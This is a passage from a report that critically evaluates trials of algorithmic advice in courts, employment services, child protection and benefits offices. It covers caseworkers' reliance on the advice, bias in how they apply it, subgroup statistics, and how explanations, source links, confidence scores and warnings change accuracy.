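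Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could easily have missed a useful gain. If a quarter of the people released committed a new crime, a simple comparison of the two groups would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Adjusting for case characteristics, as the researchers did, would narrow it somewhat. The judge's agreement with the advice rose by only 5.6 points. Even if every changed decision had corrected a mistake, accuracy could have risen by more than that only if the judge also moved away from the advice in some cases.

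A larger problem for other courts is that the evidence comes from one judge. The margin of error covers chance differences between defendants, not between judges, and more hearings with the same judge wouldn't change that. Judges do seem to differ. In the bail override study by Angelova and colleagues, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did not. If the Dane County judge was unusually good, the tool had less room to improve decisions there than it would elsewhere. A trial meant to guide other courts would need many judges, each deciding some cases with the recommendation and some without.

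The results are also interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them to illustrate their method. They considered only the choice between release and cash bail. The judge could also order a defendant to take drug tests, be monitored or stay away from someone, and the scores may have improved those decisions.

### A weak forecast in Fribourg

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a trial of an algorithm meant to help the employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg identify people at risk of long-term unemployment early and give them more support. After a first meeting, caseworkers answered questions about the jobseeker's motivation, salary expectations and applications, and estimated how long the person would take to find a job. The algorithm combined their answers with administrative records to make its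 own forecast. Caseworkers saw the forecast for a random half of their jobseekers. The analysis covers 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014.

The algorithm's forecasts were barely informative. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. When the algorithm predicted 100 more days of unemployment for one person than for another, the actual difference averaged 4 days. For the same gap in the caseworkers' estimates, it averaged 33 days. Both were also too optimistic, by an average of 65 days for the algorithm and 82 for the caseworkers.

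The algorithm had seemed more accurate during development, when its forecasts were off by an average of 58 to 93 days, depending on the group of jobseekers. But the canton had collected the caseworkers' answers for only five months before building it, so many people in the data were still looking for work. The developers used older records of similar people to fill in how long these searches would last. An agency can avoid this surprise by testing forecasts on new jobseekers and waiting for the outcomes before showing the forecasts to anyone.

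As a sign that the forecasts were still useful, Arni and Körtner report that about 60% of them differed from the caseworker's estimate in the right direction. For example, the forecast was longer than the estimate when the person stayed unemployed for longer than the caseworker expected. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random forecasts can also do well on this measure. If a caseworker expects 300 days, a number drawn at random from the usual range will probably be lower, and so will the actual duration. An evaluator could check for this by shuffling the forecasts among the jobseekers and recalculating the percentage. Only the amount by which the real percentage exceeded the shuffled one would be evidence that the forecasts contained information about individual jobseekers.

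There is little evidence on whether the forecasts changed caseworkers' beliefs. Caseworkers gave a second estimate about three months later, for only 1,174 jobseekers. Those who had seen a forecast lowered their estimates by about eight days more than those who hadn't, a difference that chance could explain. By then they had also watched the person look for work for three months, which would have outweighed most of what they learned from a forecast. People who found jobs quickly may also be missing from the second survey. If the forecasts affected who found a job quickly, the two groups in that survey are no longer properly comparable. Asking for the second estimate a minute after showing the forecast would have avoided both problems.

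### More meetings for the people who needed them least

Caseworkers who saw a forecast were, on average, about as likely as the others to hold a second meeting within 30 days, but the forecasts changed who got those meetings. Showing the forecast increased early second meetings by about 6 percentage points when it was 90 days or less, and made hardly any difference when it was over 180 days. The canton had wanted the opposite pattern. Swiss guidelines at the time called for a meeting at least every two months with people who had good prospects, and one or two a month with most of those who faced obstacles.

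The effect on meetings was 7.0 points larger for short forecasts than for the middle group of 91 to 180 days, with a standard error of 2.6. This is weaker evidence than it would be if it were the only comparison, because the researchers compared both short and long forecasts with the middle group on four outcomes, which were meetings, training programmes, sanctions and the number of applications caseworkers required. If these eight comparisons were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 6%. The result holds up when the researchers replace the three groups with a continuous measure, so it is probably real, but a second trial would be valuable.

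The meetings may have helped people with short forecasts find jobs. The share of them who left unemployment for a job within three months was about 7 percentage points higher when the caseworker saw the forecast. After twelve months, the effect no longer differed clearly between people with short and medium forecasts, so some people with short forecasts may have found the same jobs earlier. Their later earnings were similar with and without the forecast. Nobody knows whether the same meetings would have done more for people at risk of long-term unemployment.

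Fribourg shows that the four stages don't always depend on one another. The forecasts contained little information, and there is little sign that they changed caseworkers' beliefs, yet they changed what caseworkers did. Advice can change decisions without changing beliefs if it affects what happens to a caseworker when a case goes badly.

### Avoiding blame for a missed forecast

Arni and Körtner propose that caseworkers were protecting their reputations. When someone stays unemployed for a long time, a supervisor usually can't tell whether the caseworker did too little or the person was hard to place. A forecast that the person will find work in 60 days removes some of that doubt. If the person is still looking after 150 days, the caseworker has to explain why.

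In their model, a supervisor expects each case to end within κ times the forecast, where κ is a measure of leeway. A caseworker can shorten unemployment through effort, measured as the fraction by which she reduces the duration she would otherwise expect. To meet the supervisor's expectation, she needs

minimum effort = 1 − (κ × forecast / expected duration)

When κ = 1 and a caseworker expects a jobseeker's search to take 100 days, a forecast of 80 days means the caseworker has to shorten the search by 20%, and a forecast of 50 days means shortening it by half. A forecast of 120 days requires no extra effort. The caseworker therefore has to make more effort for jobseekers with shorter forecasts, even though they appear to need less help.

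Luck also affects how long a search takes, so a second version of the model includes the chance of missing the target. In this version, extra effort matters most when the target is difficult but achievable. A caseworker who expects a search to take 300 days has little reason to try to meet a forecast of 60, because she will probably miss it even with extra effort. The model therefore predicts that caseworkers will respond most strongly when the forecast and their own estimate are both short.

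Combining the published regression coefficients gives the effect of showing the forecast for each pairing, measured as the percentage-point change in the share of jobseekers with an early second meeting.

| Caseworker's own estimate | Forecast up to 90 days | Forecast 91–180 days | Forecast over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +12.9 | +5.5 | −3.6 |
| 91–180 days | 0.0 | −7.0 | −0.5 |
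| Over 180 days | +5.9 | −2.2 | +0.4 |

The largest increase is where the model predicts it, but the rest of the table fits less well. When a caseworker expects 80 days and the forecast is 150, she will probably meet the target without trying, yet early meetings increased there too. They fell by 7 points where the caseworker's expectation and the forecast were both in the middle. The model can explain this drop only if caseworkers took time from those jobseekers to spend on others. Most of these estimates are imprecise, so the table neither refutes the model nor strongly confirms it.

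The model also assumes that supervisors see the forecasts and use them to judge caseworkers, which the trial did not test. Survey evidence makes some performance pressure plausible. Among Swiss employment caseworkers, 23% had written targets linked to a national performance index, and another 57% had no formal targets but discussed performance measures with their supervisors. These figures are not evidence that anyone compared a jobseeker's progress with the forecast.

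### Were caseworkers picking the easy cases?

A more familiar explanation is *cream-skimming*, in which staff concentrate on the clients who are easiest to help because this improves the staff's own results. Arni and Körtner's main evidence against it comes from jobseekers whose forecasts caseworkers could not see. Caseworkers could still have favoured easy cases in this group by using their own predictions, but they were no more likely to arrange early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly.

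The performance index gives offices only limited reason to favor people who would soon have found work anyway. Half of the index depends on how many days of benefits people receive, and another 40% on long-term unemployment and people using up their benefits. An office therefore also gains by shortening long spells of unemployment.

This counts against the explanation that caseworkers knew which cases were easy and favoured them all along. It doesn't rule out that they wanted to favour easy cases but didn't trust their own judgement about which ones were easy. Such caseworkers could have booked another meeting when a forecast confirmed their hopeful first impression, which would also produce the largest increase where both estimates were short. The forecasts were less accurate than the caseworkers' own estimates, but the caseworkers had no way of knowing that. The trial didn't record how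 sure caseworkers were of their estimates, or whom they thought meetings would help most.

The trial is also old, and the staff disliked the system. Some data are missing because many refused to fill in the questionnaire until supervisors made it nearly compulsory. Caseworkers might respond differently to a forecast that proved right more often, though Arni and Körtner's account implies that a more credible forecast could make missing it even more embarrassing.

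### Cover from blame, or a penalty for disagreeing

When a tool recommends an action, fear of blame can push staff towards taking it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky that makes this effect unusually easy to see. Judges there could already hear whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants, while the method of calculating risk stayed the same.

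Recommendations seem to affect judges' decisions in ways other than by informing them. After this one was introduced, decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones, even though judges already had the risk level. Part of that rise could have occurred because the law also began requiring judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that they had already been using it in about 80% of cases, and adjusting for the rest gives the 30% to 40% increase for borderline cases. Albright also looked at people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, whose risk level was unlikely to surprise judges, and found that lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

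Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to it if a released defendant committed a crime. The study provides good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but weaker evidence for this explanation. Judges may also have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a couple of words over the phone was enough.

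McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who bears more blame for a mistake if she made it against the advice. Suppose a judge believes that detaining someone who would not offend does 1 unit of harm and releasing someone who would offend does 3. She should then detain a person only if the risk of an offence is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose she expects to be blamed if she releases someone against a recommendation to detain and the person offends, and she counts that blame as 4 more units of harm. Her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5%. If detention is recommended for a person whose risk she puts at 20%, she will detain them, even though she believes that release would be better for the public.

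In the paper's simplest example, the judge and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the person offends if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the judge alone gets 25% of cases wrong. A simple recommendation, based on whether the algorithm's number is above one half, cuts this to 12.5%. But if she is so afraid of blame that she always follows a recommendation to detain, she gets 18.75% wrong, losing half the improvement. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation would be worse than none, because the judge stops using what she knows.

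Judges in Kentucky probably responded to the recommendations more because following them gave protection from blame than because ignoring them brought a penalty. A judge who ignored a recommendation to release someone and kept them in jail was unlikely to face criticism, since nobody could show that the person would have behaved well outside. Neither explanation fits Fribourg easily, because the algorithm there gave a forecast and recommended nothing. A caseworker couldn't defend a long spell of unemployment by saying that she had followed a forecast of 60 days.

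### Telling the explanations apart

An agency could repeat the Fribourg trial by randomly assigning cases to three groups. Nobody would see the forecasts for the first group, only caseworkers would see them for the second, and both caseworkers and supervisors would see them for the third. Caseworkers would have to know which forecasts their supervisors could see. If caseworkers hold the extra meetings because they fear blame for missing the forecast, only the third group should get them. If the second group gets just as many, caseworkers are probably using the forecast to choose easy cases, or responding to it for some other reason of their own.

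The effect of adding a recommended action should depend on caseworkers' incentives. Suppose some caseworkers see "60 days" and others see "60 days, no early meeting needed". If following the advice protects them from blame, or if they are penalized for disagreeing with it, the second group should hold fewer early meetings. If supervisors judge them only by whether the person finds work within 60 days, both groups should hold the same number.

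Cover for mistakes made following the advice is harder to distinguish from a penalty for mistakes made against it, because both make following the advice safer than overriding it. In the later study by Angelova and colleagues, judges followed more recommendations to detain when an election was approaching. They may have feared a penalty for mistakes made against the advice, but worry about voters might have led them to detain more high-risk people even without an algorithm.

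The missing evidence is about how supervisors or the public react when a case goes wrong. These invented figures are the shares of bad outcomes that lead to a complaint against the caseworker.

| | No recommendation | Followed the recommendation | Overrode it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover from blame | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Penalty for disagreeing | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Overriding is 20 points more dangerous than following in both rows, so records from cases with a recommendation can't be used to tell the rows apart. The first column can, and the agency can fill it in from any trial that hides the recommendation in some cases, as long as it records which bad outcomes led to a complaint and compares cases of similar difficulty.

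## Checking for unequal effects on clients

A tool can make caseworkers more accurate on average while making their decisions worse for some clients. An agency can audit the tool's advice to see whether it is harsher for one group than for another, but that audit won't show how caseworkers use the advice. They may follow the same advice more readily for one group than for another.

### An even-handed tool and uneven decisions

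Suppose a tool flags 100 benefit claims from each of two groups as fraudulent, and 60 of the flags in each group are correct. Caseworkers review every flag and either stop the payments or override the tool.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags followed | 54 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Wrong flags followed | 12 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Claims stopped | 66 | 86 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 70 |

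After caseworkers review the flags, 28 honest claimants in group B lose their benefits, compared with 12 in group A. An auditor who examined only the tool would miss this gap, because the tool flags both groups equally often and is equally accurate for both. Overrides still help both groups, since 40 honest claimants in each would lose their benefits if caseworkers accepted every flag. The agency could therefore truthfully say that its staff correct the tool's mistakes, even though their overrides created the gap.

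*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) uses the term *selective adherence* for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Unequal override rates alone don't prove selective adherence, because they can have other causes. Caseworkers might have fewer documents from one group, and so less chance of spotting an error. If the tool were wrong more often about one group, caseworkers should override it more often for that group.

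A gap can also arise when no individual treats the groups differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Albright on judges who received risk assessments. The racial gap in detention grew partly because judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and partly because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more. An evaluator should therefore compare how each caseworker treats the two groups, as well as the totals.

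### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for selective adherence by asking people to imagine that they sat on the board of a Dutch high school. Three teachers were finishing a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that human consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate.

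The score and the written evaluation always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a good or mixed written evaluation, while a colleague with a higher score had a bad one. Dismissing the teacher who scored 4 counted as following the score. In the second and third experiments, that teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent.

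| | Followed algorithm's score | Followed consultants' score | Followed score, Moroccan-Dutch name | Followed score, Dutch name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 12.3% | 8.6% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 8.3% |

The researchers found no automation bias, which they defined as deferring more to an algorithm than to a human expert when other evidence contradicts both. The citizens treated the two sources about equally, and the civil servants followed the algorithm less than the human expert. Most people ignored the score, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. They weren't necessarily right, because the exercise had no correct answer, and a score that really was 95% accurate might have deserved more weight than a personnel officer's remarks.

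The comparison of names covers only participants of Dutch descent (792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants). Among the citizens, about 47 of 383 dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan name and 35 of 409 when she had a Dutch one. The difference is significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.042) but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.083).

Most of that difference came from people who thought the consultants had produced the scores. They followed the score 12.9% of the time for the Moroccan name and 6.2% for the Dutch one. People who thought an algorithm had produced the scores followed them 11.6% and 10.6% of the time, a gap of one percentage point with a margin of error of about six. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice, because the two gaps did not differ significantly. But the experiment was too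 small to show that the gaps were the same, and the algorithm results alone provide hardly any evidence of selective adherence.

The civil servants did the opposite and were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan name (p = 0.020). They took part weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials had checked the flagged applications by hand. The authority wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality. The country's data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

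Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They point out that among the 498 civil servants who didn't know that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, which is not a significant difference. That comparison has a margin of error of nearly five points, so it can't rule out the gap of about four points found among all the civil servants, and it doesn't measure how people responded to the names. The civil servants may also have wanted to look fair, since they belonged to a survey panel with links to the government. The experiments don't show whether civil servants are less prone to selective adherence than other citizens or were only more careful in February 2021.

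### Professionals who knew that the AI could discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with biased advice. It recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

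The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and had decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing both applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done the sums or how much that person had repaid.

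The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 477 to see recommendations from a "generic" AI and 474 to see recommendations from a "fair" one. The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans because it used gender and nationality, which the fair AI did not use. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

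People were equally likely to follow either AI, so the warning didn't make them more sceptical. Human oversight therefore did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and people's own preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one. Before making any choices, participants had rated gender as the least important characteristic, while Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. Perhaps they accepted advice that ignored gender because they cared little about it, and overrode advice that ignored nationality because they cared more about nationality.

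These results are a problem for the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight to reduce risks to fundamental rights. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

But participants may have followed the generic AI because it seemed likely to earn them more. Its predictions were about 91% to 92% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the fair AI. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers did not test either AI on new applicants. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A caseworker isn't usually paid according to her clients' outcomes, but an agency that judges her by error rates or job placements gives her a similar reason to accept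 biased advice.

### Does discretion narrow racial gaps?

Research on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County is more encouraging about human judgement. In a later paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county introduced its risk score. They found that racial and socioeconomic gaps in investigation rates stayed about the same, and that workers did not override the tool more for one group than for another. The gaps were much smaller than they would have been if the county had followed the score alone.

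Cheng and colleagues (2022) also compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made by itself. The Associated Press reported that research from Carnegie Mellon University, apparently the same study, found that the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for a "mandatory" investigation in its first years. Workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

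Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison is purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They are right when it comes to deciding whether to adopt the tool, but the comparison is still useful for examining what the workers add, as is T − A.

A larger problem is that a gap can narrow even when workers correct none of the tool's errors. Suppose the tool alone would investigate 60% of Black children and 40% of white children. If workers follow it in half of all cases and toss a coin in the rest, they will investigate 55% and 45%. This halves the gap, but only because workers ignored information, and some children in danger will go without a visit. A smaller gap is an improvement only if the workers' decisions are at least as accurate as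 the tool's.

Rittenhouse and colleagues made the comparison that matters for adoption, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before workers had the tool, they were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Among referrals with similar scores and circumstances, the gap was about 6 points. Among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which the researchers had to estimate, the gap was 8.8 to 10.5 points.

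After the tool arrived, the overall gap fell by 3.3 points and the gap among families with similar scores fell by 3.1. Most of the change occurred among the high-risk referrals that the county investigates by default. That default leaves workers less room to treat Black and white families with the same score differently, so the gap probably narrowed because the county limited workers' discretion.

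The gap in how often children were removed from home within three months also fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. The researchers estimated this using a comparison group of abuse allegations that state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. They had no such group for decisions to investigate, so their estimate for those decisions assumes that Black and white families' investigation rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. Earlier trends support this assumption. Two of the three researchers lead a wider research programme on risk models in human services, so an independent replication would be valuable.

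This fall seems to contradict De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that the gaps did not change, but sample size may explain the difference. Their first hotline paper analysed 11,802 referrals, which would give a margin of error of nearly four points on a change in the gap, enough to miss a fall of three.

### Equal decisions, equal errors and equal harm

Two agencies that claim to treat clients equally can mean different things by it. In this invented example, two offices each decide 1,000 applications from group X, 800 of them eligible, and 1,000 from group Y, 900 of them eligible. An eligible client who is wrongly refused wins an appeal after an average of half a month in group X and two months in group Y, where fewer people can get help with an appeal.

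| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| **First Street office** | | |
| Applications refused | 15% | 15% |
| Eligible people refused | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 60 of 900 (6.7%) |
| Months of benefits delayed | 10 | 120 |
| **Station Road office** | | |
| Applications refused | 23% | 14% |
| Eligible people refused | 40 of 800 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Months of benefits delayed | 20 | 90 |

Both offices harm the two groups unequally. First Street refuses both groups equally often, but eligible applicants in group Y are more than twice as likely to be refused as eligible applicants in group X. Station Road makes errors at the same rate for both groups, including wrongly approving 5% of ineligible people in each, so it refuses more people from group X.

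No amount of training would let an office equalise everything. If b is the share of a group that is ineligible, w the share of eligible people refused and m the share of ineligible people approved, then

refusal rate = b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × w

If two groups have the same w and m but different b, their refusal rates must differ unless w + m = 1, which would mean the decisions are no better than chance.

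The narrower gap in hotline investigations describes decision rates. Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at errors and found that needless investigations and missed cases both became less common for Black and white children. But they judged errors by whether the child was later removed from home. Removal is itself an agency decision and is less likely if nobody investigates, so a missed case can be counted as a correct decision.

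In the Colorado trial, which measured harm through hospital records, comparing investigation rates alone would have missed a disparity in harm. Grimon and Mills found that teams without the score investigated Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families at about the same rates as other children with similar risk scores, but all three groups later suffered significantly more harm than other children.

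### Small groups in large trials

When Colorado teams could see the score, the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were between 50% and 80% smaller, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a significant joint result (p < 0.01), which Grimon and Mills withdrew after discovering that a statistical command had mishandled variables with the same name.

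The results for Black children are the most striking but also the least certain. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk scores than other children with similar scores. With the score, the rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest subgroup in this comparison may have had as few as 23. A rate of around 50% among 23 children has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, or more if some are siblings. Grimon and Mills detected no increase in harm among the low-scoring Black children, but with so few children they could have missed a serious increase.

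Grimon and Mills estimate that if the county had simply investigated the children with the highest scores, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the score did. The gaps were smaller when people made the decisions using the score, although some of the estimates are imprecise.

Subgroup tests need so many cases because the evaluator has to estimate the tool's effect in each group and then subtract one from the other, and both estimates contain error. If p is the smaller group's share of all cases, and outcomes vary equally in both groups, the number of cases grows by this factor:

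cases for comparing groups / cases for the average effect = (average effect / difference between groups)² / (p × (1 − p))

If two groups are equally large and the difference between them is as big as the average effect, the evaluator needs four times as many cases to detect the difference as to detect the average effect. If the difference is half as big, the evaluator needs 16 times as many. Black children made up 3.6% of the Colorado sample, so even a difference as big as the average effect would require about 29 times as many children, or more than 130,000. Missing records add to the problem, and the Colorado agency had not recorded the ethnicity of 34% of the children.

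The same arithmetic applies to the Northampton trial, where Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes. If a fifth of its 4,752 referrals concerned minority children, and 30% of all the children received services, the margin of error on a change in the gap would be at least six percentage points. Baron and colleagues could then have found no evidence of a wider gap even if it had grown by five points.

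An agency can't recruit more minority clients for a trial, but it can make each group half the sample in a test with known answers. The evaluator gives caseworkers the same file and recommendation and randomises only the client's name, so differences between files can't explain the result. Unlike the Dutch exercise, such a test can include recommendations known to be wrong and show whether caseworkers catch fewer errors for one group. If caseworkers follow wrong advice about half the time, detecting a five-point difference takes roughly 160 of them, each with 20 wrong recommendations split evenly between the two kinds of name. The test should include many other files to hide its purpose, because caseworkers who guess it may be fairer than usual.

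## Changing how recommendations are shown

If caseworkers accept too much bad advice or reject too much good advice, an agency can change how it displays the advice without changing the model. It can add an explanation, a link to the rule, a confidence score or a warning. It can also ask caseworkers for their own answer first, or show the advice only in some cases. Each change relies on a guess about how caseworkers will react, so an evaluator should test it against the existing display.

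The test has to measure caseworkers' accuracy after correct advice (c) and after wrong advice (w) separately, because many changes raise one and lower the other. The earlier identity, T = A × c + (1 − A) × w, then gives the effect on total accuracy.

In an invented example, a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Without the tool, caseworkers would get 70 of the other 100 right. The agency adds a warning that the tool makes mistakes.

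| | Existing display | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions after right advice (900 cases) | 810 | 774 |
| Correct decisions after wrong advice (100 cases) | 30 | 50 |
| Cases of over-reliance | 40 | 20 |
| Assisted accuracy (T) | 84.0% | 82.4% |

The warning halves over-reliance, but it also makes caseworkers reject 36 more right answers, so accuracy falls. With the same effects on c and w, it would raise accuracy only if the tool were right less than 83% of the time. A warning that raises accuracy with a weak tool can therefore lower it after the agency upgrades the model.

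None of the experiments below tested display changes on caseworkers. Most participants were crowd workers, freelancers or other lay people, so the results are more useful for choosing which changes to test than for predicting their effects in a benefits office.

### Explanations and links to sources

An explanation can help a caseworker catch an error if its reasons are visibly bad. But language models also write fluent reasons for wrong answers, which can make those answers more convincing. A link to a source lets the caseworker check the answer against something the model didn't write.

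*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 308 US adults from the crowdwork site Prolific. Each person answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an AI's answer, which was right half the time. The AI's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The last column applies the formula for T to a tool that is right 85% of the time, like Nava's chatbot in Los Angeles.

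| Display | c | w | T in the experiment (A = 50%) | T if A were 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 60.4% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 69.1% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 67.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 71.4% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Links raised accuracy by 10 points after wrong answers and by 6 points after right ones, though the 6-point increase could be due to chance. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the improvement on wrong answers. But the combination would still produce higher accuracy than links alone with any tool that is right more than about 57% of the time, because caseworkers would see right answers more often than wrong ones. This assumes that people respond to a good tool's answers as they did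 to this poor one's.

The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and most of them still got the question wrong, although the linked pages were generally accurate. Links added about 11 seconds to a question when the AI was right and about 30 seconds when it was wrong.

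An evaluator should record clicks in conditions close to normal work. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and clicked on sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The tasks differed, but people probably also check more when a researcher is listening.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil appeared alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. People were right 30% of the time after explanations like this, compared with 17% after consistent ones. However, only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the claims in those three may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

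A reader who follows a web link still has to find the relevant sentence. The court assistant in Los Angeles highlights the quoted passage in the case file, though nobody tested it against a version without citations. Worledge and colleagues describe a related experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A benefits chatbot could do something similar with a link that opens the policy manual at the highlighted rule.

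### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the tool's estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right. It could help caseworkers decide when to follow the advice, which the Los Angeles caseworkers seemed to find difficult.

Suppose a tool answers 200 yes-or-no questions, showing 90% confidence on half of them and 60% on the rest. It gets 90 of the first hundred right and 60 of the second, or 75% overall. A caseworker working alone would also get 75% right, with the same accuracy in each group. If she follows the tool when it shows 90% and relies on herself when it shows 60%, she will get 90 + 75 = 165 right, or 82.5%.

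This works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the answers marked 90% are right. If the tool showed 90% on every question, she would follow it every time and get 150 right, no more than she would alone. An agency can check calibration on cases with known answers before any caseworker sees a score. The caseworker also needs a realistic idea of her own accuracy, which is harder to check.

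The evidence that people use such information well is mixed. Kim and colleagues summarise several recent experiments that highlighted the doubtful parts of a language model's reply or added phrases expressing uncertainty. Some of these methods helped people rely on the model appropriately and others didn't. An agency that tries confidence scores should look at c and w separately for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. If caseworkers accept more advice at both levels, the scores are making the tool more persuasive without helping them tell good advice from bad.

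### Warnings about the tool's limitations

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts that the court also required a warning listing concerns about the tool to accompany the scores.

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested such warnings on 878 US lay people with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Participants also got no better at identifying who would reoffend. Plainer wording made no difference, nor did telling participants that the predictions were not very accurate.

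The researchers did change behaviour when they combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. Much as in the invented example, though, participants followed the advice less in the wrong cases, when it was closer to the truth.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success in three experiments with 616 people. Participants classified images of tissue from fictitious patients, 60 with an AI's help and then 25 without it. The AI's mistakes were all of the same kind. People followed its wrong suggestions less often when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone.

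But in the third experiment, people who received the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who had no AI. An evaluator who compared only the two displays would have approved the warning and missed that the tool was still increasing errors. A test of displays should therefore include a group that sees no advice.

The two sets of results may differ because participants who doubted the advice in the medical task could check it. They could look at the image again and apply a clear rule about the proportion of dark cells, but there is no such rule for predicting reoffending. If so, warnings are more promising for questions that caseworkers can check in a manual than for forecasts about clients.

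### Asking for a first answer

If caseworkers must answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, they may defend their first answer. This could prevent bad recommendations from changing correct answers, but it could also prevent good recommendations from correcting mistakes.

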